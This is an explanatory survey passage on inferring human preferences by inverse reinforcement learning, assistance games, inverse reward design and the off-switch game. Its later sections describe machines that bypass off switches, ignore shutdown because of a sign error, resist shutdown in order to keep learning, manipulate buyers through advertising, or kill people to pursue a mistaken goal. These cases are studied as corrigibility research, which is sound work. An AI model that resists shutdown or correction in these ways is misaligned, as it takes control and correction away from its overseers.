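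*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, by Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, handles another kind of mistake similarly. Its agents plan a little, act, and then plan again, so they can fail by not looking far enough ahead. An observer who knows this can infer the agent's goal from a failed attempt.

A known bias can even make behaviour more informative. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards she prefers, so her path doesn't reveal her preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she likes more.

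### Learning the biases from data

Any list of biases will be incomplete. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A machine that accounts for people's tendency to underestimate how long things take can infer that she wanted to finish on time, but one that assumes the wrong bias may infer that she enjoys writing through the night.

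They therefore tried to learn the planner itself, using a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. They could train the network to reproduce a demonstrator's behaviour, and could also adjust the reward function until the network's policy matched that behaviour.

They knew the theorem, so they added assumptions, including that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They then tried two ways to learn the planner. In the first, they gave the algorithm the demonstrator's reward in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks, and it learned her planner from those and inferred her reward in the rest. In the second, they gave it none of her rewards. It started with a network trained to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the planner and reward together.

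The demonstrators were 12 simulated agents on 14-by-14 grids. One of the six types planned perfectly, and the others were naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. The researchers made a second version of each type that chose by the softmax formula. They scored each method by having a perfect planner pursue the inferred reward and measuring how much true reward it collected.

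| How the machine modelled the demonstrator | True reward collected, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect choice | 67.0% |
| Assumed softmax choice | 79.7% |
| Learned the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned planner and reward together, starting near rationality | 86.4% |
| Learned planner and reward together, from a random start | 2.6% |

Learning the bias did better on average than assuming the wrong one, but only with help. The last row illustrates the theorem. Without a rational starting point, the network settled on a planner and a reward that fitted the behaviour well but were almost worthless. It also made the best predictions, correctly predicting 72% of the perfect planner's actions on new grids, compared with 64% for the version that started near rationality. This clearly supports Christiano's point that better predictions need not mean a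 better account of what someone wants.

All five rows use a neural network to plan, and the network introduces errors of its own. When the researchers replaced it with an exact planning algorithm that assumed no bias, the score for the perfect planner rose to 98%. They conclude that the network's inaccuracy lowers scores by more than learning the biases raises them. Their full results support this only for demonstrators without random noise, where the exact algorithm scored between 88% and 99% even if the demonstrator was biased. It scored 9% with a noisy but otherwise unbiased demonstrator, and its average over all 12 demonstrators was 72%, well below the learned planners.

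Inferring what real people want from their behaviour would be harder. Shah and colleagues call it a strong assumption that a person plans the same way across tasks, because people probably have different biases for different tasks.

### Adding what behaviour leaves out

Armstrong and Mindermann respond to their theorem by proposing normative assumptions. These are assumptions about what people are likely to want, or what counts as a mistake, that no amount of observation could establish. People must already share some of them, since they regularly judge what others want and when others are mistaken, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions would let the machine infer the rest from data. The near-rational starting point in the Shah experiments is one such assumption, and Armstrong and Mindermann gave an earlier version of that work as their example of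 a promising attempt.

A machine may not be able to avoid such assumptions even by looking inside the person's head. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss this using a poker hand. Alice has a full house and will lose only if Bob holds the last two tens, which is unlikely, although he has been betting very confidently. She calls. This action is consistent with two exactly opposite rewards. She may want the money and be going by the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the tens.

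Examining her decision procedure would distinguish them, because in one version she estimates her chances from the cards and in the other from Bob's manner. But the observer would need to know which part of the procedure represents the cards, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled. The observer could instead watch what she does when Bob's cards are face up. If she calls with the winning hand, she presumably wants the money, but this inference already assumes that she isn't trying to lose.

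In some settings, the necessary assumption about what people want is uncontroversial. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study by Anderson and colleagues of professional tennis players, who surely want to win the game. The researchers set the reward at 1 for winning and 0 for losing, and restricted the form the players' beliefs could take. They could then infer how servers thought the direction of a serve affected their chances of winning. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, turn this into a general method. The researcher chooses a standard of ideal behaviour, and the computer learns how the decision-maker departs from it, for example through overoptimistic beliefs. This suits fields such as medicine, where people can often agree on the goal, but it is much less useful for finding out someone's goals in life.

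Distinguishing wishes from mistakes also matters when a machine can change how people behave. Suppose an advertising system shows someone a manipulative advertisement and she buys the product. Her purchase is consistent with either wanting the product or having her judgement bypassed. Armstrong and Mindermann say that a machine overrides someone's reward when it puts her in a situation where her behaviour serves that reward badly. By that definition, detecting manipulation requires knowing her reward. They add that a machine with this knowledge may still have an incentive to take over, because a person who chooses imperfectly would get more reward if someone else chose for her.

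### Mistakes that fade

Recent work makes narrower claims. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the ambiguity to an AI system's beliefs about how the world works. It examines which actions the system might take in a new situation, given all the sets of beliefs that fit its past behaviour, instead of singling out one set.

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, study people who are still finding out what they like. A new subscriber to a film service, for example, might try every genre before settling on thrillers. Ordinary IRL would count her early experiments as evidence of her tastes. The researchers instead assume that her mistakes diminish over time, and prove what an observer can learn under that assumption.

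Suppose first that he knows only that her average loss per choice, compared with always choosing the best genre, shrinks towards zero. He can then find what she likes best simply by guessing each time that it is whatever she chose last. With rewards between 0 and 1, a machine that acts on these guesses loses at most 1 more in total than she does. But no rule can recover how much she likes the other genres. If she watches only thrillers from the start, she may dislike the others or enjoy them just as much.

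The observer can learn more if the viewer's choices are softmax-rational given her current opinion of each genre, and those opinions approach the truth. He can then estimate her rewards from how often she has chosen each genre. With β = 1, a viewer who picks thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and horror 10% values them at about 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96 relative to the average of the three. Her early experiments distort these estimates, but they make up a smaller share of the record as it grows. If her opinions improve fast enough, the average error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of choices, though it falls more slowly for genres she rarely picks.

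Here the normative assumption is that people want whatever they eventually settle into doing. This is reasonable for choosing films, but it fails for a man who smokes every day and keeps trying to quit. His mistake does not fade with time, so further observations strengthen the machine's inference that he wants to smoke.

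## How much harm does a slightly wrong model of the person do?

Because behaviour alone cannot reveal a person's planner, every practical method of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes one, and no assumed planner matches a real person exactly. Researchers call this mismatch misspecification. A small mismatch sometimes causes only a small error in the inferred reward, but it can cause a larger one.

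### Good predictions, wrong values

Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans (2017), in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warned that a model can predict someone's actions well and still get her values badly wrong. Suppose she does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model based on the assumption that she enjoys boring work predicts her actions correctly on 99 days. A model with the right goal could be correct every day, but it scores worse if it makes two mistakes about how she pursues that goal. Training for accurate prediction would then favour the wrong model, which can fail when circumstances change. If a short cut to the goal appears, that model predicts that she will carry on with the boring work.

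Steinhardt and Evans think it reasonable to expect that the details of how a person works would reveal her goal, but they point out that language models with the tree structure of grammar built in had predicted text worse than simpler models without it. The available data don't help much either, because internet companies mostly hold short snapshots of many people. Where they follow one person for years, they see her reading course notes online but probably not passing the exam.

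An observer can also go wrong because he misses something about the person's situation or her biases:

| What the observer misses | What she does | What he may infer |
|---|---|---|
| She doesn't know the café has closed | Walks there and comes home | She wanted a walk |
| She forgets her passwords | Resets them again and again | She means to keep resetting them |
| She is unable to take some action | Never takes it | She strongly values not taking it |
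| She procrastinates | Leaves a paper until the last day | She hardly cares about the paper |

Steinhardt and Evans simulated the last case. Writing the paper takes 1 unit of effort, and finishing early is slightly better, so someone who chose perfectly would write it on the first day or never. After the writer had waited six days, an observer who allowed only for random mistakes was very confident that finishing was worth less than that effort to her. When she finished on the ninth and last day, this observer attributed all her behavior to random mistakes, and the estimate returned to roughly where it had started. An observer who also allowed for hyperbolic discounting never became confident that she didn't care about finishing.

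A wrong model of the person can still fit the data well. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that maximum entropy IRL can return a definite reward even when the person doesn't choose as the model assumes, but that reward may not be the one she actually has.

### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stated the problem mathematically. Write f for the observer's model of how a reward becomes a policy, and g for the way the person really chooses. If her true reward is R*, the observer sees the policy g(R*) and settles on a reward R_h for which

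f(R_h) = g(R*).

The model f is robust to g if every such R_h is close enough to R*, whatever R* is. Skalse and Abate also require f to give good answers when it is correct, and they exclude behaviour that f treats as impossible. They use two standards of "close enough": R_h and R* must either have the same best policies or, more strictly, rank all policies in the same order. The stricter standard matters when a machine can't find the best policy and has to choose among worse ones.

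| Observer's model | When he still finds the best policies | When he still ranks all policies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice | Only if the model is exactly right | Never, even if the model is right |
| Softmax applied to a perfect planner's values | If she takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes | If nothing is wrong except β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | If nothing is wrong except the amount of randomness |

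Softmax is therefore much safer to assume than perfect choice. Suppose a person choosing between two options picks the one she likes less one time in ten, however much is at stake. An observer who assumes softmax choice with β = 1 correctly infers which option she prefers, but he infers the same difference in reward, ln 9 or about 2.2, whether she is choosing a career or a sandwich.

A wrong β only rescales the reward, so it doesn't change the ranking. The scale would still matter if a machine had to weigh one person's reward against another's.

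### Small errors in the discount factor

None of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, even by the weaker standard. In 2022 Skalse and Abate presumed that if these were nearly right, the inferred reward would be nearly right too. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), also by Skalse and Abate, proved that it need not be.

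Measuring the harm requires a distance between rewards. One way to calculate it is to remove everything from each reward that can't affect how it ranks policies, such as potential shaping, rescale what is left to a standard size, and take half the straight-line distance between the results. A distance of 0 means that the two rewards rank policies identically, 0.5 that they are roughly unrelated, and 1 that they rank policies in opposite orders. Any error in the discount factor, however small, can leave the inferred reward at a distance of about 0.5 or more from the true one.

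This happens because shaping moves reward between earlier and later steps, and the discount factor sets the exchange rate. Take the swimmer who can reach the beach on foot or by train. Her discount factor is 0.9, but suppose the observer thinks it is 0.95. Under his assumption, both of these rewards fit her behaviour exactly:

| Inferred reward | Walk to beach | Go to station | Take train | Go home from station | Value of train route at 0.9 |
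|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 4 | −1.4 | 8.0 | −1.3 | 5.8 |
| Extreme | 4 | −50.8 | 60.0 | 50.7 | 3.2 |

Under her true reward, the train route is worth 6.2 and the walk 4. A machine that used the extreme reward with the correct discount factor would choose the walk. If it also used the wrong discount factor, 0.95, the two errors would cancel and it would choose the train, at least while her surroundings stayed the same.

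The second reward has to be extreme to do this damage. With a discount error of 0.05, the machine picks the wrong route only if the observer thinks that being at the station is worth more than about 44 to her. With an error of 0.01, the threshold is about 220. The theorem covers every possible reward, so one such case is enough to make a model fail. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that this is a worst-case analysis, and suggest that researchers might avoid the problem by considering fewer rewards, provided the true one is still among them. For instance, if she gets reward from only one kind of step, a wrong discount factor can't change which policies are best.

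### Small errors in the dynamics and in behaviour

An observer's errors about how the world responds to actions cause similar problems. In one of Skalse and Abate's examples, an agent moves on a slippery grid. When she tries to go right, she is equally likely to move right, up and right, or down and right. She may value each outcome at 1, or she may value a straight move at −1 and each diagonal at 2. The average is 1 in both cases, so she behaves the same way. But an observer who thinks the floor isn't slippery can't tell whether she likes or dislikes going straight right, which is the only outcome he believes possible.

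Skalse and Abate also studied people whose behaviour differs only slightly from what the model predicts. Neither softmax model is robust to this. Opposite rewards can produce almost identical behaviour, so a tiny error in the model can reverse the inferred preference. With β = 1, for example, the model might predict that a walker who very slightly prefers north will go north 50.1% of the time. If she actually does so 49.9% of the time, we would infer that she very slightly prefers east.

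If she is nearly indifferent, this mistake does her almost no harm, and the distance overstates the harm because it rescales every reward to the same size. But someone who cares a great deal and chooses carelessly can also make near-even choices, and the mistake would do that person serious harm.

### Do better models give better rewards?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, although they too found a worst case, which applies to continuous actions such as steering. For any set of recorded actions, they can construct a demonstrator who is arbitrarily close to the observer's model and for whom those actions are the most likely, but whose reward the observer gets badly wrong. This demonstrator greatly overvalues the exact recorded actions but not very similar ones. The researchers consider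 such a person unlikely.

Their main result is a limit on the error:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between her policy and the model's.

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The positive number c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. This condition can fail even in a three-by-three grid, where going up is best when the unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not in between.

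Hong and colleagues also proved that the divergence grows at most in proportion to an error in the discount factor or the dynamics. These limits are very loose. In their grid experiment, with five actions and a discount factor of 0.98, the formula allows a divergence in the hundreds if the demonstrator uses 0.97, even though the unknown reward could only be between 1 and 4. A better model also lowers only the upper limit on the error, and doesn't necessarily lower the error itself.

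The experiments are therefore more informative than the formula:

- **Grids.** Simulated demonstrators crossed three 8-by-4 grids towards a goal worth 3, past lava and a stopping place worth 1. Three moves in ten went astray. Some demonstrators underestimated this risk, and others discounted the future too steeply. The observer allowed for neither bias and had to infer what the goal was worth.
- **A landing game.** In Lunar Lander, a player steers a spacecraft onto a pad, and the observer had to infer where the pad was. Some simulated players misjudged the power of their engines, while others had not finished learning the game.
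- **Real players.** Ten people played a version with simpler controls. They tended to allow too little for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways.

In all three, the reward error was small when the model was nearly right and grew as the model got worse. In the simulations, it grew less than proportionally.

The result with real players is weaker than it sounds. The researchers trained a network to imitate the ten people's combined play and treated the network's policy as the true human policy. They then supplied the observer with models that mixed this policy with near-perfect play, and found that error fell as the share of the human policy rose. The models improved because the researchers added more of the correct policy, which someone modelling people from scratch doesn't have. That person may fix one fault while introducing another.

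### When biased people reveal more

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan asked how much an observer can learn from a biased person if he models her bias correctly. They used simulated people, because an experimenter can't choose a real person's biases or check her true reward. They created each bias by changing one part of the Bellman equation. An optimist, for example, exaggerates the chance of good outcomes, and a short-sighted person plans only a few steps ahead.

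The experiment used 20 random environments, each with ten states and 64 candidate rewards. With 30 recorded actions and the right model of the person, the observer learned more from a biased person than from a perfect chooser for every type of bias except a distorted view of gains and losses. This comparison uses the most informative strength of each bias, and at many other strengths the observer learned less.

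The same happened in a driving simulation with four candidate rewards. When the driver planned three steps ahead, the observer typically gave the true reward a probability of about 50%. This fell to 44% for five steps and 25% for seven, which is no better than guessing. More far-sighted drivers merged between two cars whatever their reward. Short-sighted drivers left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, so the observer could infer how much they cared from their driving.

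The observer had this advantage only because he knew the bias. When he assumed ordinary softmax choice instead, his inferences were sometimes worse than his initial beliefs, because he became confident of the wrong reward. In one grid, a short-sighted person went for a small reward nearby because she couldn't see the larger one further away. The observer concluded that the larger reward couldn't be worth much more to her.

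In many cases, knowing the type of a person's bias but misjudging its strength still gave much better results than assuming softmax choice. Even confusing two forms of short-sightedness, a steep discount factor and a short planning horizon, did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness altogether.

### Why the theorems look worse than the experiments

Theoretical and experimental results both show that a wrong model of the person can make an observer confident of a badly wrong reward. The results seem to conflict on small errors, especially errors in the discount factor, which did little harm in the experiments.

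The main reason is how much of the reward is unknown. Hong and colleagues assume that the data would single out one reward if the model were right, and their observers had only one number to infer. Observers in the random environments of *Human irrationality* had three. Shaping requires more of the reward to be unknown. Suppose the swimmer's observer already knows every reward except the one for taking the train. If he wrongly assumes a discount factor of 0.95 and watches how often she sets out for the station, he infers a reward of about 7.5 instead of 8, so the same mistake that could otherwise send her on the wrong route makes almost no difference.

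The two groups also measure error differently. Hong and colleagues use the ordinary distance between the numbers that define the rewards. Skalse and Abate object that two opposite rewards can be very close by this measure if both are small. They add that doubling a reward can count as a large error even though it changes no decision.

The experiments are good evidence that an imperfect model is usable when someone has already specified most of the reward. No one has done that for human values, so the theorems are a better guide to what could go wrong with them, though they can't show how often it would.

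### Newer ways to model people

Recent work mostly tries to make the model of the person more accurate. People attend to only part of a situation when they plan, and *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) reports that standard IRL can fail to capture such behaviour. The paper describes a way to estimate from someone's actions what biases her attention, and applies it to small test problems and to driving. Another approach is to infer a person's false beliefs along with her reward. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) cites a 2020 method by Gong and Zhang that does this for beliefs about how the world responds to actions.

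*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes training a machine to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without an explicit model of the person. The machine would learn from tasks where the reward is already known. This avoids choosing a planner by hand, but someone has to supply the known rewards, which is feasible for a robot's tasks but much harder for a person's deeper values.

Other researchers keep the softmax model and adjust β. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) does this for the human judgements used to train language models, setting β separately for each response. Earlier methods set one β for each question, so a low value on a question that tempts people into error also discounts the judgements of those who avoided the error.

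## Does it help if the person and the machine cooperate?

The previous sections describe machines that learn from people who act as if nobody were watching. A person who knows that a machine is learning from her can teach it, and the machine can ask her questions.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes cooperation part of the problem by giving the machine a fixed objective of maximizing the person's reward. This avoids a flaw in having the machine learn a person's reward function by inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and then pursue it as its own. As in Russell's coffee example, a machine that learned this way from someone who wants coffee would try to get coffee for itself.

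Another problem with the plan is that IRL assumes she makes her coffee efficiently, which is a poor way to teach the machine. A good teacher would explain the steps, and show the machine where she keeps the spare coffee and what to do if the pot has stood on the hotplate too long. The machine might ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or practice making coffee while she corrects it, even if its first attempts are bad. Ordinary IRL doesn't account for this kind of teaching, or for the machine's questions and practice.

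### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called their model cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), and researchers now usually call it an assistance game. It has two players, a human H and a robot R, and these parts:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S | The states of the world |
| A^H and A^R | The actions open to the human and to the robot |
| T(s′\|s, a^H, a^R) | The chance of each next state, given the present state and both actions |
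| Θ | The possible values of θ, which encodes what the human wants |
| R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) | The reward, which both players receive |
| P₀(s₀, θ) | The probability of each starting state and each θ |
| γ | The discount factor |

At the start, chance picks s₀ and θ according to P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the human sees θ. At every step they both see the state, act, see each other's action and receive the same reward. The best pair of policies maximises

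E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ^H, aₜ^R; θ) ].

The reward contains no bonus for teaching or learning. The human teaches and the robot learns only when this raises the reward they share.

Finding the best pair is easier in an assistance game than in the general problem where two cooperating players each have private information, for which known algorithms take doubly exponential time. In an assistance game, θ is the only private information and it never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore imagine a coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step he gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that lists what to do for each possible θ. He then sees her action and updates his beliefs about θ.

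This turns the game into a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single decision-maker can't see the whole state. Its hidden states are pairs of a world state and a θ, so there are only |S| × |Θ| of them. The robot therefore never needs to remember the whole history, because the current state and its beliefs about θ are enough.

The reduced problem is still hard. With five human actions and 20 possible values of θ, the coordinator has 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, rules to choose from at every step. The coordinator is also hypothetical, and nobody can program a person to follow its rules. "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" leaves open how a real person and a robot would settle on policies that fit together.

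*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which the human and the assistant play repeatedly and each learns separately. The human sees something about the world that the assistant can't, and the assistant sees only her actions. Over many rounds, the paper's algorithms guarantee about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the reward that the best pair of policies would have earned. The paper also proves that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable in the worst case, though particular games can be much easier.

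### An expert can be a poor teacher

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a game about office supplies to show that the best way to do a task isn't always the best way to teach it. A woman makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely.

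Suppose θ is 0.49, so she likes staples slightly more. An expert who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would infer that θ is somewhere below 0.5, take the average of that range, 0.25, and make 90 staples.

| She makes | Worth to her | The robot makes | Worth to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

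She gives up 0.02 herself and gains 4.1 from the robot. In the best pair of policies, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. An expert would do so only if θ were exactly 0.5.

Another experiment compared a simulated expert with a simulated teacher on a grid where some areas were worth more than others. The expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond its location. The teacher visited both good areas. Across 500 random rewards, a robot using maximum entropy IRL did better on all three measures after the teacher's demonstrations. However, the teacher knew exactly how the robot would interpret her movements, which few real users would know.

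Sometimes a robot that doesn't expect to be taught leaves the person with no way to correct it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot take turns building a four-block shape. The robot assigns an 80% probability to the person wanting an L and 20% to her wanting one other shape. Two blocks are already stacked. If she wants the L, she can put the next block on top or at the side, but if she wants the other shape, she has to put it at the side.

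If she puts the block at the side, ordinary IRL treats this as weak evidence that she wants the other shape, because someone who wanted an L would do the same half the time. If the robot initially gives the other shape probability b, the updated probability is at most 2b/(1 + b), which here is a third, so the robot finishes the L. It also finishes the L if she puts the block on top, so she can't get the other shape with either move.

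A robot that expects to be taught would instead reason that someone who wanted an L would have put the block on top, because that move can't suggest the other shape. A block at the side must therefore mean the other shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, in a class of games where actions can distinguish the goals like this, one round of such reasoning finds the best strategy and reveals the goal in a single step.

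Other researchers have worried that this kind of robot will misread people who are not trying to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it still gives people more control, because it responds more to what they do. But this responsiveness can hurt someone who isn't thinking about the robot. Suppose people who want an L put the block at the side half the time without meaning anything by it. The robot that assumes people are teaching would then build the right shape for only 60% of them, whereas the ordinary one, which always builds an L, would be right for the 80% who want one.

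### A written reward as evidence

People also reveal what they want when they write a reward function, even a bad one. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that a machine should treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one. To interpret that evidence, the machine has to know which situations the designer had in mind.

The robot that fetches the walker's dinner tramples the café's flower beds because she left flowers out of its reward. If she wrote and tested that reward on streets without flowers, a penalty of 5 for stepping on them, a bonus of 5 or no reward at all would have produced the same behaviour there. The robot therefore can't infer from the omission whether she minds it stepping on flowers.

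The formal assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that work well where they expect the machine to operate:

P(written reward | true weights w) ∝ exp(β × E[w·φ]).

Here E[w·φ] is the average true reward the machine would earn by following the written reward in the designer's training environment. A higher β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of each possible true reward.

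The exact calculation is impractical because the computer would have to work out how well every other reward the designer might have written would have performed. One of the paper's shortcuts reduces the problem to IRL. The computer works out how the machine would behave in training under the written reward, treats that behavior as if it came from β expert demonstrations, and runs maximum entropy IRL on them.

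The machine must then act on its uncertainty. If the dinner robot thinks crossing the flowers is equally likely to bring a penalty of 5, a bonus of 5 or no reward, the average is zero, so a robot that maximises the average still takes the short cut through them. The paper therefore has the machine plan for the worst of the likely rewards, so the robot assumes the penalty and goes round the flowers.

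In the experiments in "Inverse Reward Design", a designer wrote rewards for a robot using maps of dirt and grass, but the test maps also contained lava. A robot that followed the written reward literally could drive into the lava. A robot that treated the reward as evidence of what the designer wanted reliably avoided lava when its sensors identified each type of ground. It also did better than the literal robot when lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. Treating the reward as evidence still helped when the robot had only 50 noisy measurements of each square and no lava detector. Both robots did worse when they first classified every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot was fairly likely to mistake some lava for the target. The other robot had to find rewards that fitted the behaviour and also estimate how uncertain to be about them, and classifying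 the squares first made it harder to find those rewards.

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) notes that planning for the worst case also makes a machine avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold, and predicts that the machine will need to ask the designer questions. It also assumes that the designer's mistakes are random and that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the machine can measure. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the true reward need not be one the designer could have written, but the machine still needs a prior over the possible rewards.

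### The off-switch game

A machine pursuing almost any fixed goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. As Russell puts it, a machine can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether making the machine uncertain about the goal could remove that reason. In their game, a machine considering an action can bypass the off switch and act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait while a person decides whether to allow it.

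Suppose the action is worth 10 to her with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Switching off is worth 0. She knows which case it is, and the machine doesn't.

- **Act at once:** 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4.
- **Switch off:** 0.
- **Wait:** 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, because she stops the action when it would harm her.

The machine does best by waiting, and its gain of 3 equals the harm she prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if she always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better when the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad for her.

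The machine defers because her decision gives it information. If lightning struck the switch at random three times in ten, waiting would be worth only 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, so the machine would act without waiting.

The gain shrinks as the machine becomes more certain, and it can become a loss if the person makes mistakes. In the table, the stakes are the same and she picks the wrong option at a fixed rate.

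| Chance that the action is good | Act at once | Wait, she never errs | Wait, she errs 10% of the time | Wait, she errs 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 6.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 7 |

In this example, the machine prefers to wait only if her error rate is lower than its own chance of being wrong. A machine that is certain gains nothing by waiting, and it will bypass the switch if it thinks she might err at all. Bypassing the switch can be right. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

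Designers can't solve the problem by making every machine very unsure. Suppose an action has a 99% chance of being good, but the designer makes the machine believe that the chance is 70%. The machine will wait for the decision of a person who errs 10% of the time, and it will earn 8.9 on average instead of the 9.8 it would earn by acting at once. The paper reports that this loss grows when the machine has more actions to choose from.

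*The Off-Switch Game* analyses human error only for softmax choice and normally distributed beliefs. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of error, and shows that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the person knows everything relevant. A machine can still always defer to a rational person who is fully informed, but it has no incentive to defer if it sees everything she sees. Between these extremes, giving her more information can even make the machine less willing to defer.

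### When the machine's model is wrong

The off-switch result applies to a machine that is already trying to serve the person. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that building such a machine is a difficult open problem, and proposes a way to make a machine accept shutdown whatever its goal.

Even a machine built to serve a person can contain errors. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a machine that chooses between a safe action, worth 1 to the person, and a risky one, worth 2 − 52θ. The risky action is worth 2 to her if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. She knows which value is correct, but the machine assigns them equal probability. One machine in ten has a sign error and calculates the risky action's worth as 2 + 52θ, which gives 2 or 54.

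The faulty machine is as uncertain about θ as the others, but it rates the risky action higher whatever θ is, so it takes that action whatever the person says. One time in 20 she loses 50, an average loss of 2.5, which outweighs anything she could gain the rest of the time. An off switch doesn't help, because the machine expects to do better by ignoring it.

Carey tried several repairs:

| Repair | Result |
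|---|---|
| Force the machine to stop when told to | She can earn 0.9 on average, unless the machine finds a way round the switch |
| Also give it a large reward for stopping | Working machines stop too, so she earns nothing |
| Instead, make stopping worth as much to it as carrying on | Works if going round the switch costs the machine a little, but fails if it gains a little |

He also considers a proposal by Smitha Milli and colleagues, in which the machine obeys for a trial period and goes on obeying if its model predicted her orders badly. If the machine can't tell a good action from a bad one and records both as the same action, it would predict her orders perfectly, stop obeying, and take the bad action forever.

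The off-switch theorem is still true, but it requires the machine to have the right beliefs about θ. Carey argues that people need an off switch most when something in the machine has gone wrong, so the switch should not depend on everything else being right. He recommends a small, separate shutdown module that programmers can check rigorously, and an incentive for the machine to keep it.

This seems right, because an error in the machine's model of a person can make it misread her attempt to stop it.

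### What if the machine has learned all it can?

A related objection concerns machines that learn well. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes a machine that considers three goals equally likely to be right. When it starts to pursue the first, its programmers reach for the off switch, so it concludes that one of the other two must be right. Suppose its best plan for a goal is worth 100 if that goal is right and nothing if it is wrong, and that people left to themselves would achieve 60. Picking one of the two remaining goals is then worth 50 on average and shutting down is worth 60, so the machine should let its programmers switch it off.

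But it can also avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal. This is worth nearly 100. A machine that can foresee this will resist being switched off now, even though it is still uncertain.

If the right goal is on its list, people also get nearly 100, and its resistance may do them little harm. The danger is that the list omits the right goal. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of a machine that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips but unsure what colour they prefer. It asks them, learns that they like red, then kills them and makes red paperclips.

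The same blog post prints an exchange about this between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose Machine Intelligence Research Institute had raised the objection. Russell makes three main replies:

- Avoiding shutdown in order to study people is itself an action they might object to. Unless it is certain to be harmless, the off-switch argument applies to it too, and the machine should ask first.
- A machine should never be certain of a false goal. The paperclip machine is certain only because its designers gave every other goal a probability of zero.
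- If the prior excludes the true goal but includes one that would give people 99.9% of what they could have had, they would probably still do far better than on their own.

Yudkowsky answers that a machine will stop deferring once more evidence isn't worth collecting, even if it is still uncertain, and that it can predict when this will happen. He thinks that any learning rule people can now write down would by then have settled on something far from human values. A machine with a perfect rule would be safe to leave in charge, but people still couldn't switch it off, and if the rule turned out to have a mistake, they couldn't correct it.

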